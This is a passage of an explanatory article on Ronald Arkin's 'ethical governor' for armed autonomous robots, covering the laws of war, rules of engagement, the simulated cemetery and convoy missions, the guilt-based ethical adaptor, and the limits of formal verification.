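# What simulated battlefield scenarios can show about robotic compliance with the laws of war

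## What is an ethical governor, and what do the laws of war ask of it?

An ethical governor is a software component that sits between an armed robot's control system and its weapons. It checks each lethal action the control system proposes against a set of encoded rules, then allows, changes or blocks it. Some of these rules come from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which are the treaties and customs that limit conduct in armed conflict. Others come from rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), led the group that built the best-known prototype. The group reported it in 2009 after testing it on a simulated unmanned aircraft.

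In a later paper for the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin used the roboticist's idea of autonomy, in which a person programs a machine in advance and delegates decisions to it. Unlike the philosopher's idea, this doesn't involve free will or moral agency. A robot with lethal autonomy can attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. A commander still sets the mission, but nobody has to look at the scene and approve the shot just before it is fired. The governor adds an automatic check at that point.

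### Between the controller and the weapons

A robot of this kind has a behavioural controller, software that uses sensor readings and a mission plan to choose the next action, such as turning, following or firing. Without a governor, the controller sends its commands straight to the actuators, the motors and release mechanisms that carry them out. Arkin's group added the governor as a separate component that every lethal command must pass through before it reaches the actuators.

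The governor takes four inputs: the proposed action, the output of the robot's perception system, the stored rules, and any outside intelligence that arrives over a military network. It turns the incoming data into assertions, short statements about the situation such as "target is within the kill zone". It then compares these with its constraints, each of which encodes one rule, either a prohibition on lethal action or an obligation to take it. A lethal action must breach no prohibition and fall under at least one obligation. If it fails either test, the governor suppresses it and reports to the operator and the robot's planning software which constraint blocked it, so that they can plan again. If it passes, a further step searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least incidental harm, and this step can still end in a refusal.

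The group also stated the aim formally. Let ρ be an action the robot is about to take, and let P_unethical be the set of all unethical lethal actions. Every ρ that reaches the actuators must satisfy ρ ∉ P_unethical, and the governor is supposed to ensure this by replacing any offending action with the "null response", meaning no lethal action. The formula is about actions that really are unethical in the situation, while the program can only test whether the assertions it has received trigger one of its stored constraints. The program's test matches the formula if the constraints are right and the assertions are true.

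Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, in which a pair of weights spins with the engine's shaft. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and close the throttle, which keeps the speed within set bounds. Arkin reasoned that a behavioural controller is also a sort of engine, and that the bounds on its performance can be ethical ones. The comparison works well for the device's position and purpose, but less well for its input. Watt's weights turn with the shaft whose speed they regulate, whereas the ethical governor has no direct contact with the people on the ground and acts on a description of them produced by other software.

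### The Army project

The prototype came out of a three-year project that began in July 2006 with money from the U.S. Army Research Office. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) wrote that the project aimed to find out what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public thought about lethal robots, and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. He called the code an artificial "conscience" and hoped it might let robots act more humanely than people do under the stress of combat.

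In an opinion survey that Arkin's group finished in October 2007, 56% of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The figures are a poor guide to public opinion at large because the survey was online, the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, and only 11% of the participants were women.

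The governor was one of several mechanisms in the second half of the project. Arkin also proposed building ethical limits into the robot's behaviours from the start, so that the controller would seldom propose an unlawful attack. A model of guilt would change the robot's behaviour after it had done wrong, and a "responsibility advisor" would make clear to operators, before a mission, who would answer for the robot's use of force. The governor was meant to stop any unlawful attack that the controller still proposed.

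The group built the prototype in MissionLab, its own software for specifying robot missions. MissionLab can run a plan on real or simulated robots, according to the project page, Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. The governor's test scenarios, which include enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery and a convoy near a hospital, used simulated robots. The final report declared all the project's goals met, which is fair because the goals were to design, implement and test a prototype. Arkin did not consider the prototype ready for use in the field. Eight years later, in the UNODA paper, he still described the whole field of ethical autonomy as being in the "very early stages of basic research" and any use in battle as "likely a decade or two away".

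### The law in outline

Most of the rules that matter for a governor are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 8 June 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Five of these rules come up repeatedly.

- Distinction (Article 48). The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Roboticists call the practical task target discrimination.
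- Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57). Even against a lawful target, an attacker must hold back if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The usual name for such incidental harm is collateral damage.
- Precautions in attack (Article 57). Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and they must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
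- Protection of those hors de combat, or out of the fight (Article 41). Nobody may attack an enemy who is already in the attacker's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself. The protection lasts only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.
- Civilian status in case of doubt (Article 50). If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52 sets up a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship.

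Not every state has accepted the Protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its online casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. But custom and treaty may differ in some details. The U.S. Army paid for the governor, and *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), the Army and Marine Corps manual on the law of armed conflict, states that the United States has not ratified the Protocol and "categorically rejects" some of its provisions. Allies may interpret even a shared treaty differently, according to the manual.

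National interpretations of the laws of war also change over time. The Department of Defense press release *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a third revision of a manual first published in 2015. The revision explains much more fully what the law requires when someone determines whether a person or object is a lawful target. So anyone who encodes the laws of war in a governor has to decide whose version to use and revisit that decision later.

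Translating the chosen version into code is itself hard. Arkin wrote in the UNODA paper that ethical rules are mostly abstract, that their conditions are open to interpretation, and that two of them may conflict in the same situation with no settled way to choose between them. Proportionality is a clear example. The treaty gives no number for "excessive", and it requires comparing dead civilians with military advantage, which have no common unit.

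These articles also regulate how an attacker establishes the facts, as well as how he acts on them, which bears directly on any simulated test. Article 57 requires him to check the target. Article 41 protects anyone he recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. Article 50 sets out what to do when the facts stay unclear. If a governor receives its target's identity as a settled fact, someone or something else has already done, or failed to do, part of what the law requires.

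### How rules of engagement differ from law

The laws of war bind every party to a conflict, and no commander can waive them. The chain of command issues rules of engagement for a particular operation, and these may differ in the next one. Under the U.S. Army and Marine Corps manual, American troops must comply with the law "as well as with any further restrictions" that the rules of engagement impose. The rules of engagement can therefore be stricter than the law but never looser. For instance, the law might permit an attack on an enemy tank anywhere in the theatre of war, while the rules of engagement confine attacks to a marked zone.

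People disagree about how tight rules of engagement should be. Chris De Cock, a retired colonel and former legal adviser at the European Union's military headquarters, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) that planners had wrongly carried peacetime restrictions into wartime orders. This is partly, he says, because military planners and lawyers still confuse two meanings of "proportionality". In peacetime operations, where human rights law governs, it means that the force must match the threat, while in armed conflict it means that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a programmer copied the wrong definition from an operations order, the governor would enforce the wrong standard even though it worked as programmed.

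The prototype stores the laws of war and mission orders separately. Constraints that encode the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, and changing them requires two separate authorisations. Constraints from the rules of engagement sit in a short-term memory that holds the orders for the current mission. Prohibitions can come from either source, but the obligations to use force come from the rules of engagement. This is appropriate because the five principles above restrict attacks and none of them requires one. In the UNODA paper, Arkin wrote that the obligation has to come from a human commander before the governor will permit an attack.

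### Law, software and facts

Suppose an armed drone circles over a road where an enemy soldier lies beside a burnt-out truck, his rifle an arm's length away. The controller proposes to fire. The governor has an obligation to engage enemy soldiers and one prohibition that might apply, which forbids an attack whenever the assertion "target is wounded" is true. Whether the drone does the right thing depends on three separate questions.

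This prohibition does not match the law. Article 41 protects a soldier whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself. A lightly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target, but the prohibition would protect him too. It would not protect an unhurt soldier who surrenders. A commander could adopt the extra restraint as a rule of engagement, but the omission of surrender is a plain error. To find it, somebody has to compare the constraint with the treaty. This is a case of validation, which means checking that a specification, model or simulation matches the real situation it represents.

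A tester can check whether the software applies the rules correctly by setting "target is wounded" to true and seeing whether the governor blocks the shot, then setting it to false and seeing whether the shot goes through. Checking that a system does what its specification says is called verification. Engineers can sometimes also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and Arkin called such formal methods crucial in the UNODA paper. But a proof would only show that the program follows the prohibition as written, so it would not reveal that the words about surrender are missing.

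Even if lawyers repair the prohibition and the code is flawless, the governor can still make the wrong decision if it receives false facts. If the drone's perception software mistakes the motionless man for a soldier lying in ambush, it reports "target is wounded" as false. The governor then finds no prohibition and an obligation to engage, so it releases the weapon on a man who could not have defended himself. (Whether that also violates Article 41 depends on whether an attacker should have recognised his condition.) In a simulator, the scenario's author sets the actual state of the scene, called the ground truth, so the program can pass it to the governor without error. Over a real road, the robot has to infer it from camera images and any other sensor data.

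The simulated road is itself a model, so it needs validation too. If the simulation contains no smoke, no bad camera angles and no soldiers who merely look dead, good results in it are weak evidence of how a system would perform on roads that have all of these.

The word "verify" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Article 57 requires an attacker to verify the target, which means finding out what is really on the ground. Engineers verify a governor by checking its program against its specification, and they can do this without observing a single real target.

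## What happened in the simulated scenarios, and which facts were supplied?

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab on a simulated fixed-wing drone flying a "hunter-killer" mission along a preset route. The drone was allowed to attack enemy tanks, small convoys of enemy vehicles, and gatherings of enemy soldiers (which the group called musters), but only inside two marked kill zones. The first zone contained a cemetery, and the second a hospital and an apartment building. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided 500-pound bombs.

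The group assumed that the area held no high-priority targets, so it set the military necessity level at 2. This level, a score from 1 to 5 for a target's importance, determines how much collateral damage the governor permits.

The group also set the behavioural controller to attack every target the drone had discriminated, or identified as an enemy. It did this to give the governor something to stop, since a controller with the built-in ethical limits that Arkin also proposed might never have attempted an unlawful attack. The setup is therefore a fair test of whether the governor can block a bad command, but it does not show how often a real controller would issue one.

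In 2009 the group published a detailed account of two missions, one at the cemetery and one near the hospital. Arkin's final report to the Army also listed videos of the governor, its operator interface and two related programs. The written accounts describe each mission but don't give success rates or the number of repeated runs, so they are best treated as worked examples.

### From assertions to a weapon release

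Before a mission starts, an operator has to accept responsibility for it through the responsibility advisor, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a 2009 report. The advisor shows the operator each obligation to use force in plain language, followed by any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts them one by one and types his or her name. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

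When the controller proposes an attack, the governor evaluates it only if the drone has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. The evaluation has five steps.

1. A module called the evidence generator produces the assertions and posts them in a shared store called the evidence blackboard. It recomputes them every time the controller proposes an action.
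2. The governor checks whether the drone has "sufficiently discriminated" the target. If it hasn't, the drone may not attack.
3. A logic interpreter compares the assertions with all the active prohibitions. If even one comes out true, the governor blocks the attack.
4. The interpreter checks the active obligations. If none comes out true, the governor blocks the attack.
5. A module called the collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a release position that would keep the incidental harm within the permitted limit.

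Each prohibition contains a short logical formula. The one that protects cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". The interpreter checks the blackboard for both assertions, and the prohibition applies if both are true. The interpreter doesn't work out what the target is or how close it is to a landmark, because the assertions already supply that information.

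In the fifth step, the estimator searches for a weapon, starting with the one most likely to destroy the target. It checks the prohibitions again for every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, because a bomb may damage a hospital if released from one position but not from another. For each position that passes, the estimator predicts the "carnage", which combines structural damage with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest figure.

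Let X(w) be the set of release positions from which weapon w would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. Let C(w, x) be the predicted carnage at position x, and let L(n) be the limit for military necessity level n. The estimator finds the x in X(w) with the smallest C(w, x) and accepts it if C(w, x) ≤ L(n). If the predicted carnage is over the limit, or if X(w) is empty, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets the limit, the governor blocks the attack.

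The group based this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer thought this was too lenient and argued that an attacker must also try to reduce those deaths. The search over release positions is the program's version of that effort.

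When the governor blocks an attack, a component called the lethality permitter removes the lethal part of the command and the drone carries on with its mission. The algorithm also has a branch for enemies who have surrendered or are wounded, in which the governor changes the target's status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. Neither of the two published missions used this branch, so they do not show how the program would have learned that a man was surrendering.

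### The cemetery mission

In the cemetery mission, the drone finds a muster of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the first kill zone. It identifies them as enemies, and the controller issues a command to attack. The evidence generator posts assertions including "Target Within Killzone", "Target Is Discriminated", "Target Is a Muster" and "Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark".

The interpreter then evaluates the prohibitions. One, from the rules of engagement, forbids attacks outside the mission boundaries, and it is false because the soldiers are inside the kill zone. The prohibition on attacking cultural property is true because the group had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The governor therefore blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible.

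The program never reaches the obligations or the weapon search, so the target's importance makes no difference. Generals mustered in the cemetery, with a military necessity level of 5, would have been just as safe as these soldiers were at level 2.

The outcome depends on the assertion about the landmark. Without it, the interpreter would have found no relevant prohibition and then checked whether the drone was obliged to attack. In the simulation, this assertion was available as soon as the controller proposed to fire, whereas the people who faced a similar decision in Afghanistan needed much longer to establish the same fact.

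### The funeral in Afghanistan

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote that they had modelled the cemetery mission "loosely after a real world event". The event took place in July 2006 and became public that September, when NBC News published a photograph taken by an American Predator drone. The researchers worked from an Associated Press article of 14 September 2006, "Military Declined to Bomb Group of Taliban at Funeral".

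The photograph showed a large group of men standing in rows near a vehicle in open country. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the U.S. military acknowledged it had considered bombing more than 100 Taliban insurgents in southern Afghanistan. NBC put the number at about 190. The military said it had watched the group "over a significant period of time" before determining that the men were in a cemetery and were "likely" holding a funeral for insurgents whom coalition forces had killed nearby earlier that day.

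The statement gave no reason for the decision to hold fire. Intelligence officers told NBC that the rules of engagement prohibited them from targeting a cemetery. According to NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban*, officials had positively identified the men as Taliban fighters, and some officers were angry about missing a valuable target. Jack Jacobs, a retired colonel and military analyst, said the rules did not rule out attacking a religious gathering but generally prohibited attacking a religious site.

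The simulated drone and the real commanders reached the same decision, but there are three important differences in how they got there.

In 2006, people identified the fighters and worked out from the footage where they were standing. The delay suggests that the cemetery was not obvious from the air. Even afterwards, the military said only that a funeral was likely. The simulated drone did not have to recognise the cemetery, which was a labelled object on its map.

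The prototype also lists "Laws of war" as the rule's origin and keeps it in long-term memory with the other permanent prohibitions, whereas the officers treated it as a rule of engagement, which commanders can relax. NBC reported that the military could waive its rules of engagement for a sufficiently valuable target. Officials gave the example of the strike of 7 June 2006 on Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The commanders who ordered it did not know who else might be in the house, and the bombs killed Zarqawi, several of his men and three women.

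Finally, every airstrike needed approval from commanders at a regional air operations centre, and a sensitive one might go up to a general. The prototype's design replaces this with a fixed rule and an override that reverses the governor's decision to permit or forbid a shot. One operator can stop an attack instantly, but to permit a forbidden one, two authorised people have to confirm the override after the system has shown them each constraint they would be breaking. Arkin and colleagues did not generally recommend allowing people to permit forbidden attacks, and thought it might be wise to leave out that option so that the system could err only on the side of not firing.

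The same event appeared in a test of the responsibility advisor. An experimenter played an inexperienced user who selected a mission called "Taliban Muster in Cemetery". The advisor correctly presented the obligation to fire on targets and the prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. The report described the real event as "ground truth" for this test. That term is reasonable for a record of what the commanders decided, but not for a fully known scene, since the commanders themselves were unsure about the funeral.

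A second test of the advisor used video of an Apache helicopter attacking insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew fired on three men, killing two and wounding one, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor showed the user the relevant obligations towards prisoners and the wounded. This tested whether the right text appeared on a screen before a mission, and no simulated aircraft had to recognise that a man on the ground was wounded.

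### The convoy mission

In the other published mission, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The controller again proposes an attack. The interpreter finds that no prohibition applies at this stage, but one obligation does: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor then begins the weapon search.

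For this search, the group had given each weapon three damage radii and a chance of destroying the target. The following values are for a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for non-combatant casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
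| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The group called these parameters hypothetical. They are inputs that let the algorithm run, so nobody should read them as measurements of real weapons.

The drone had no chain gun on this mission, which left the Hellfire and the GBU-12. The estimator began with the GBU-12, the more effective weapon. It drew a circle for each of the three radii around each possible point of impact. At one release position, the structural damage circle covered the hospital. Releasing the bomb there would have broken the prohibition on attacking hospitals, so the estimator rejected the position.

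The apartment building had no such absolute protection. A second table, which sets the permitted collateral damage for each level of military necessity, determined whether the drone could damage it.

| Military necessity level | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The group described these values as "purely hypothetical" too. The table gives no number of deaths for "low" or "medium". The group was also inconsistent about what level 2 meant, describing the convoy's military necessity as "relatively low" when it introduced the missions and as "moderate" when it explained the result.

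At level 2 the drone could cause only limited collateral damage, so a position that damaged the apartment building was unacceptable. The estimator kept searching until it found a release position for the GBU-12 where the 500-foot structural damage circle missed both buildings, though residents of a building outside that circle could still be inside the 2,000-foot circle for civilian casualties. No position removed the danger to civilians completely. The bomb might kill the people in the taxi even from the position the governor selected. The program counted this as low collateral damage and permitted the attack.

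The necessity level therefore determined whether the drone was allowed to endanger the taxi. At level 1, which permits no collateral damage, the governor would have had to reject the same position, and the estimator would eventually have moved on to the Hellfire.

This mission needed many more facts than the one at the cemetery. The program needed the locations of the convoy, the two buildings and the taxi, and some idea of how many people were in each place, since it ranked the positions partly by expected civilian casualties. The scenario specified that a building was "heavily populated" and that the taxi was "clearly identified" and stationary. On a real street, the taxi might drive off while the bomb was falling, or another might arrive. The damage circles were also simplified, since a fixed radius doesn't account for a wall that shields people from the blast or a building that collapses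 on them.

### The adaptor and its guilt score

The accounts of both missions end with the governor's decision. They do not report what the bomb did to the convoy or the taxi, so readers cannot compare the estimator's prediction with the result. A different component, the ethical adaptor, takes over after the weapon lands.

The adaptor keeps a running score that the group called guilt, though they made clear that the robot feels nothing and the score is only a number that changes its behaviour. The score goes up when an attack does more harm than the governor predicted, or when people criticise the robot's actions. As it rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, all of them are disabled and the robot can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance. The score can't fall during the mission unless an operator overrides the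 adaptor.

In a 2012 paper, Arkin and colleagues described a demonstration in which a simulated unmanned helicopter patrolled between two kill zones. Arkin had already listed a video of this run in his 2009 report to the Army. The helicopter carried GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, and its maximum guilt score was 100. In the first kill zone, it attacked an enemy unit with a GBU bomb after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces nearby then discovered that the bomb had killed two civilians, and the helicopter itself detected that a civilian building was badly damaged.

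The adaptor computes the increase in guilt as follows:

guilt = a × (weighted harm + operator's input − robot's guilt threshold)

The scaling factor a is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. This mission had medium necessity, so a was 0.75. The weighted harm is the sum of four amounts of harm, each multiplied by a weight.

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount in this run | Product |
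|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The products add up to 77, and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75, the figure in the paper. The calculation is right, with three qualifications.

The paper multiplies an infinite weight by zero friendly casualties and treats the product as zero. This product is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, and many programming languages would return an error value, so the programmer has to add a special rule for cases with no friendly casualties. The infinite weight works as the group intended when there is a friendly casualty, since even one immediately produces maximum guilt.

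Second, given the result, the last two terms in the formula, the operator's input and the robot's guilt threshold, must both have been zero in this run or have cancelled each other out.

Third, it isn't clear what the 1 in the third row counts. The text defines this amount as the number of civilian casualties beyond those allowed, but in the example it is 1 because the robot had underestimated the harm by a "single magnitude", apparently one step on a scale such as none, low, medium and high. If both deaths counted as excess, the sum would be 2 + 100 + 25 = 127, and the guilt score would be 95.25, almost enough to disable every weapon after one attack.

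Under these weights, the two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Another 37.5 come from the unexpected level of civilian casualties and 18.75 from the unexpected damage to the building. If the governor had predicted all this harm and the mission's importance had allowed it, the score would have risen by 1.5 points. The adaptor therefore responds mainly to bad predictions. The increase also depends on the mission's importance, and the same attack would have added 77 points on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity.

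Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that they chose all of these numbers arbitrarily and wanted only to prove the concept. They did not state the score at which each class of weapon switches off. In the run, 57.75 points disabled the GBU bombs but not the Hellfires, so the helicopter used Hellfires against a target in the second kill zone. More civilians died than predicted, the score reached its maximum, and the adaptor disabled the remaining weapons. The paper doesn't show the second calculation, but if the score began at zero, this attack must have added at least 42.25 points.

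The helicopter would keep its weapons disabled until an operator overrode the adaptor or people reviewed its performance after the mission. The group hoped such a review could eventually add new prohibitions to the robot's constraints, but had not yet implemented this part.

The adaptor run is the only one of the three in which a prediction about the scene turns out to be wrong, so it comes closer to real conditions than the governor's missions do. However, the designers supplied the correct answer as well as the mistake. Ground forces were nearby, found both bodies, and got their report to the helicopter before its next attack. If the helicopter had received information only about the damaged building, its score would have gone up by 18.75 instead of 57.75.

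### Certainty about the target

All three runs depend on the robot having identified its target correctly. In 2009 the group acknowledged that a "major assumption of this research" was that a robot could discriminate targets accurately in the confusion of battle and measure its own uncertainty. The group believed this was "ultimately possible".

Arkin and colleagues repeated the assumption in 2012 but added that such discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expected robots to overtake people eventually, because robots could process information faster, carry more kinds of sensors and combine data from many viewpoints.

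Engineers can properly test one component on the assumption that another works, and they often do when they build a system in parts. But the result then depends on that assumption, which the group itself said usually did not hold.

The design included a way to handle doubt. The perception system was supposed to report each object as a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" or "non-combatant" and λ is the robot's certainty about that class. Before the mission, people would set a threshold τ for each class. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of lecture slides on Arkin's book, gives the basic rule that the response is null if λ < τ. Suppose the threshold for combatants is 0.9 and the robot reports a man as a combatant with a certainty of 0.8. It is not allowed to attack him, but it could fly closer or look from another angle to raise its certainty.

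The published accounts of the governor's missions give no values for λ or τ and report no runs in which the group varied them. The drone "confidently discriminates" the soldiers in the cemetery, and "Target Is Discriminated" appears on the blackboard as a plain true statement. The group also had not decided how the governor would combine evidence from different sources, although it thought the method would probably be probabilistic.

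The group could easily have lowered λ in small steps and checked that the governor stopped permitting the attack once λ fell below τ, but this would have tested only the comparison between the two numbers. The group would have needed a perception system to test whether a λ of 0.9 means that the robot is right nine times out of ten, and it did not have one.

A threshold for the target's identity would also cover only part of the uncertainty. In Afghanistan, the officers were confident that the men were Taliban but took a long time to recognise that the site was a cemetery. The prototype's formula for cultural property has no term for doubt about the site, and treats a landmark as either nearby or not.

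### Where the facts came from

In the field, people would supply some of the governor's inputs, as they did in the simulation. Commanders would still draw the kill zones, set the military necessity level and write the obligations. The table below covers the other inputs, which describe the scene and the effects of an attack.

| Input | What the simulation supplied | What would have to supply it in the field |
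|---|---|---|
| Identity of the target | A muster or convoy that the drone had already discriminated as an enemy | Sensors and recognition software, or analysts watching the footage, who would also have to notice surrender and wounds |
| Location of the target | A position on the simulated map, with a true or false assertion about the kill zone | Navigation equipment and sensors that can fix the position of a distant and possibly moving target |
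| Landmarks | A cemetery, a hospital and an apartment building, all labelled in advance | Current maps and lists of protected sites, plus observers who can recognise places that are missing from them |
| Civilians | A heavily populated building and an occupied taxi that stayed where it was | Estimates of how many people are present, indoors and outdoors, that remain correct until the weapon lands |
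| Blast effects | Hypothetical damage radii and chances of destroying the target | Data from weapons tests, adjusted for terrain, buildings and aiming errors |
| Damage afterwards | For the adaptor, a prompt report of two deaths from ground forces and the robot's own view of a damaged building; for the governor's two missions, no reported outcome | Troops, local witnesses, hospitals and further surveillance, whose reports may arrive late or disagree |

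## What did the runs establish about the rule logic?

The two governor missions support the claim that, if the assertions were true, the prototype did what its rules required. It blocked the attack on the soldiers in the cemetery, and near the hospital it searched for a release position that kept the predicted damage within the limit.

In both missions, the governor made the decision that its stored constraints required for the set of assertions it was given. The runs relied on the assumptions that those assertions described the scene correctly and that the decisions the constraints required matched the laws of war.

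### Testing one component at a time

Programmers often test a component by supplying its inputs themselves. To check a tax calculator, for example, they might type in an income instead of taking one from the payroll system. If the calculator then gets the tax wrong, the payroll system can't be the cause.

The same reasoning applies to the governor. If the group had connected it to a real camera and the drone had bombed the funeral, the engineers would have had to work out whether the recognition software had missed the graves, the evidence generator had measured a distance wrongly, or the logic interpreter had misapplied the rule. Labelling the cemetery on the map rules out the recognition software as the cause. In simulation, testers can also set up rare and dangerous situations on demand, such as a taxi parked near a convoy that a drone is about to bomb.

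Such a test evaluates only the rule logic, which can work perfectly and still produce the wrong decision if its inputs are wrong.

### Two missions out of a million situations

Even as a test of the logic alone, the two published missions cover very few of the possible situations. If the rules depend on n yes-or-no assertions, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, so twenty assertions would give 1,048,576, of which the missions cover two. Twenty is only an illustration, because the group did not publish its full list, though it said that it used many more constraints than it printed. Some combinations are impossible, since a target can't be both a tank and a muster of soldiers, but far more than two would remain.

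A computer checking a thousand situations a second could check all of these in less than 18 minutes. With 40 assertions, the same method would take about 35 years, so verification programs often use mathematical shortcuts that check many cases at once.

Another way to measure coverage is to count the ways the governor's evaluation can end. The group's algorithm and its prose description give six.

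| How the evaluation ends | Published governor mission that shows it |
|---|---|
| The drone has not sufficiently discriminated the target, so it does not attack | None |
| A prohibition applies and the target has surrendered or is wounded, so the governor tells friendly forces to take him prisoner | None |
| A prohibition applies for another reason, so the governor blocks the attack | Cemetery |
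| No prohibition applies, but no obligation does either, so the drone does not attack | None |
| An obligation applies and the search finds an acceptable weapon and position, so the drone attacks | Convoy |
| An obligation applies but the search finds nothing acceptable, so the drone does not attack | None |

The group also ran other scenarios, some of which may have covered the missing rows, but readers have evidence for only two of the six. A few more runs would have filled the table, so the omission is more surprising than the failure to test a million combinations.

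The weapon search would need a different kind of check because its inputs include distances, damage radii and casualty estimates, not just yes-or-no values. Testers could run it on a fine grid of positions, or use geometry to prove that certain results always hold.

### Checking every case

Model checking is a widely used method of formal, or mathematical, verification. A program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them.

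In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied this method to a "consequence engine", which they compared to Arkin's governor. The engine predicts the outcome of each action a robot could take and keeps only the least harmful ones, giving people priority over the robot. It came from an earlier experiment with small wheeled robots. Some played people walking towards a hole, and the robot under test could save one by blocking its path.

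Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a language their model checker could process and tested it without a specific environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, and the robot has a collision. These 16 yes-or-no facts have 65,536 possible combinations. The model checker explored all of them and proved that the engine never selected an action predicted to put the human in the hole unless every other action was predicted to do so too.

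This is the same kind of test as the governor's missions, since the testers supplied the predictions, but it covers every case the engine could meet within those limits.

The group also put the engine in a simple simulated world, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, which held one robot and two people. The second person fell into the hole with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner near its goal, and by the time it could tell that this person was in danger, the hole was between them. The engine's priorities were right in every case, but it looked only one action ahead, so it could not avoid a move that would leave it with no good options later.

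The verification result does not guarantee a good outcome. In a related study of an unmanned aircraft, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that the software chose the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher made the same point in workshop slides, writing that "we verify not what system does, but what it tries to do".

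A proof also depends on having the right rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, described a smart home they had programmed with the principle of double effect, which Arkin's group used in Walzer's revised form. The house was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out at night. The designers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. But the principle, as they encoded it, never allowed a bad effect to be the means to a good one. Turning on the lights counted as slightly bad, and people needed light to find their way out, so the rules forbade the evacuation.

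Dennis and Fisher thought that many people would have approved these rules without noticing the problem. They recommended verifying that the program applies its rules correctly, and also testing the rules themselves on scenarios where people already know the right answer, such as getting everyone out of a burning house. The cemetery mission could serve as such a scenario because the group had a real decision to compare it with. One comparison of this kind can expose a bad rule, but it can't show that the other rules are good.

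*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) contains a theorem that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent follows a non-trivial set of rules. The theorem does not rule out checking the governor's interpreter, which evaluates short logical formulas over a finite list of assertions. The rest of the robot is harder to check. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full formal verification as unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some of their components do not use explicit symbols and rules.

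Researchers have continued to apply the method to rules like the governor's. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and applies model checking to an unmanned aircraft as a case study.

For the governor, a tester might begin with two properties:

- always (prohibition true → no weapon released)
- always (weapon search failed → no weapon released)

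Each published mission showed one case of a rule working. A model checker would instead search for any situation that breaks either property. Arkin's group reported no such check on the prototype. Checking the algorithm as printed in 2009 against the second property would have revealed a fault.

### Mission orders that people can test by hand

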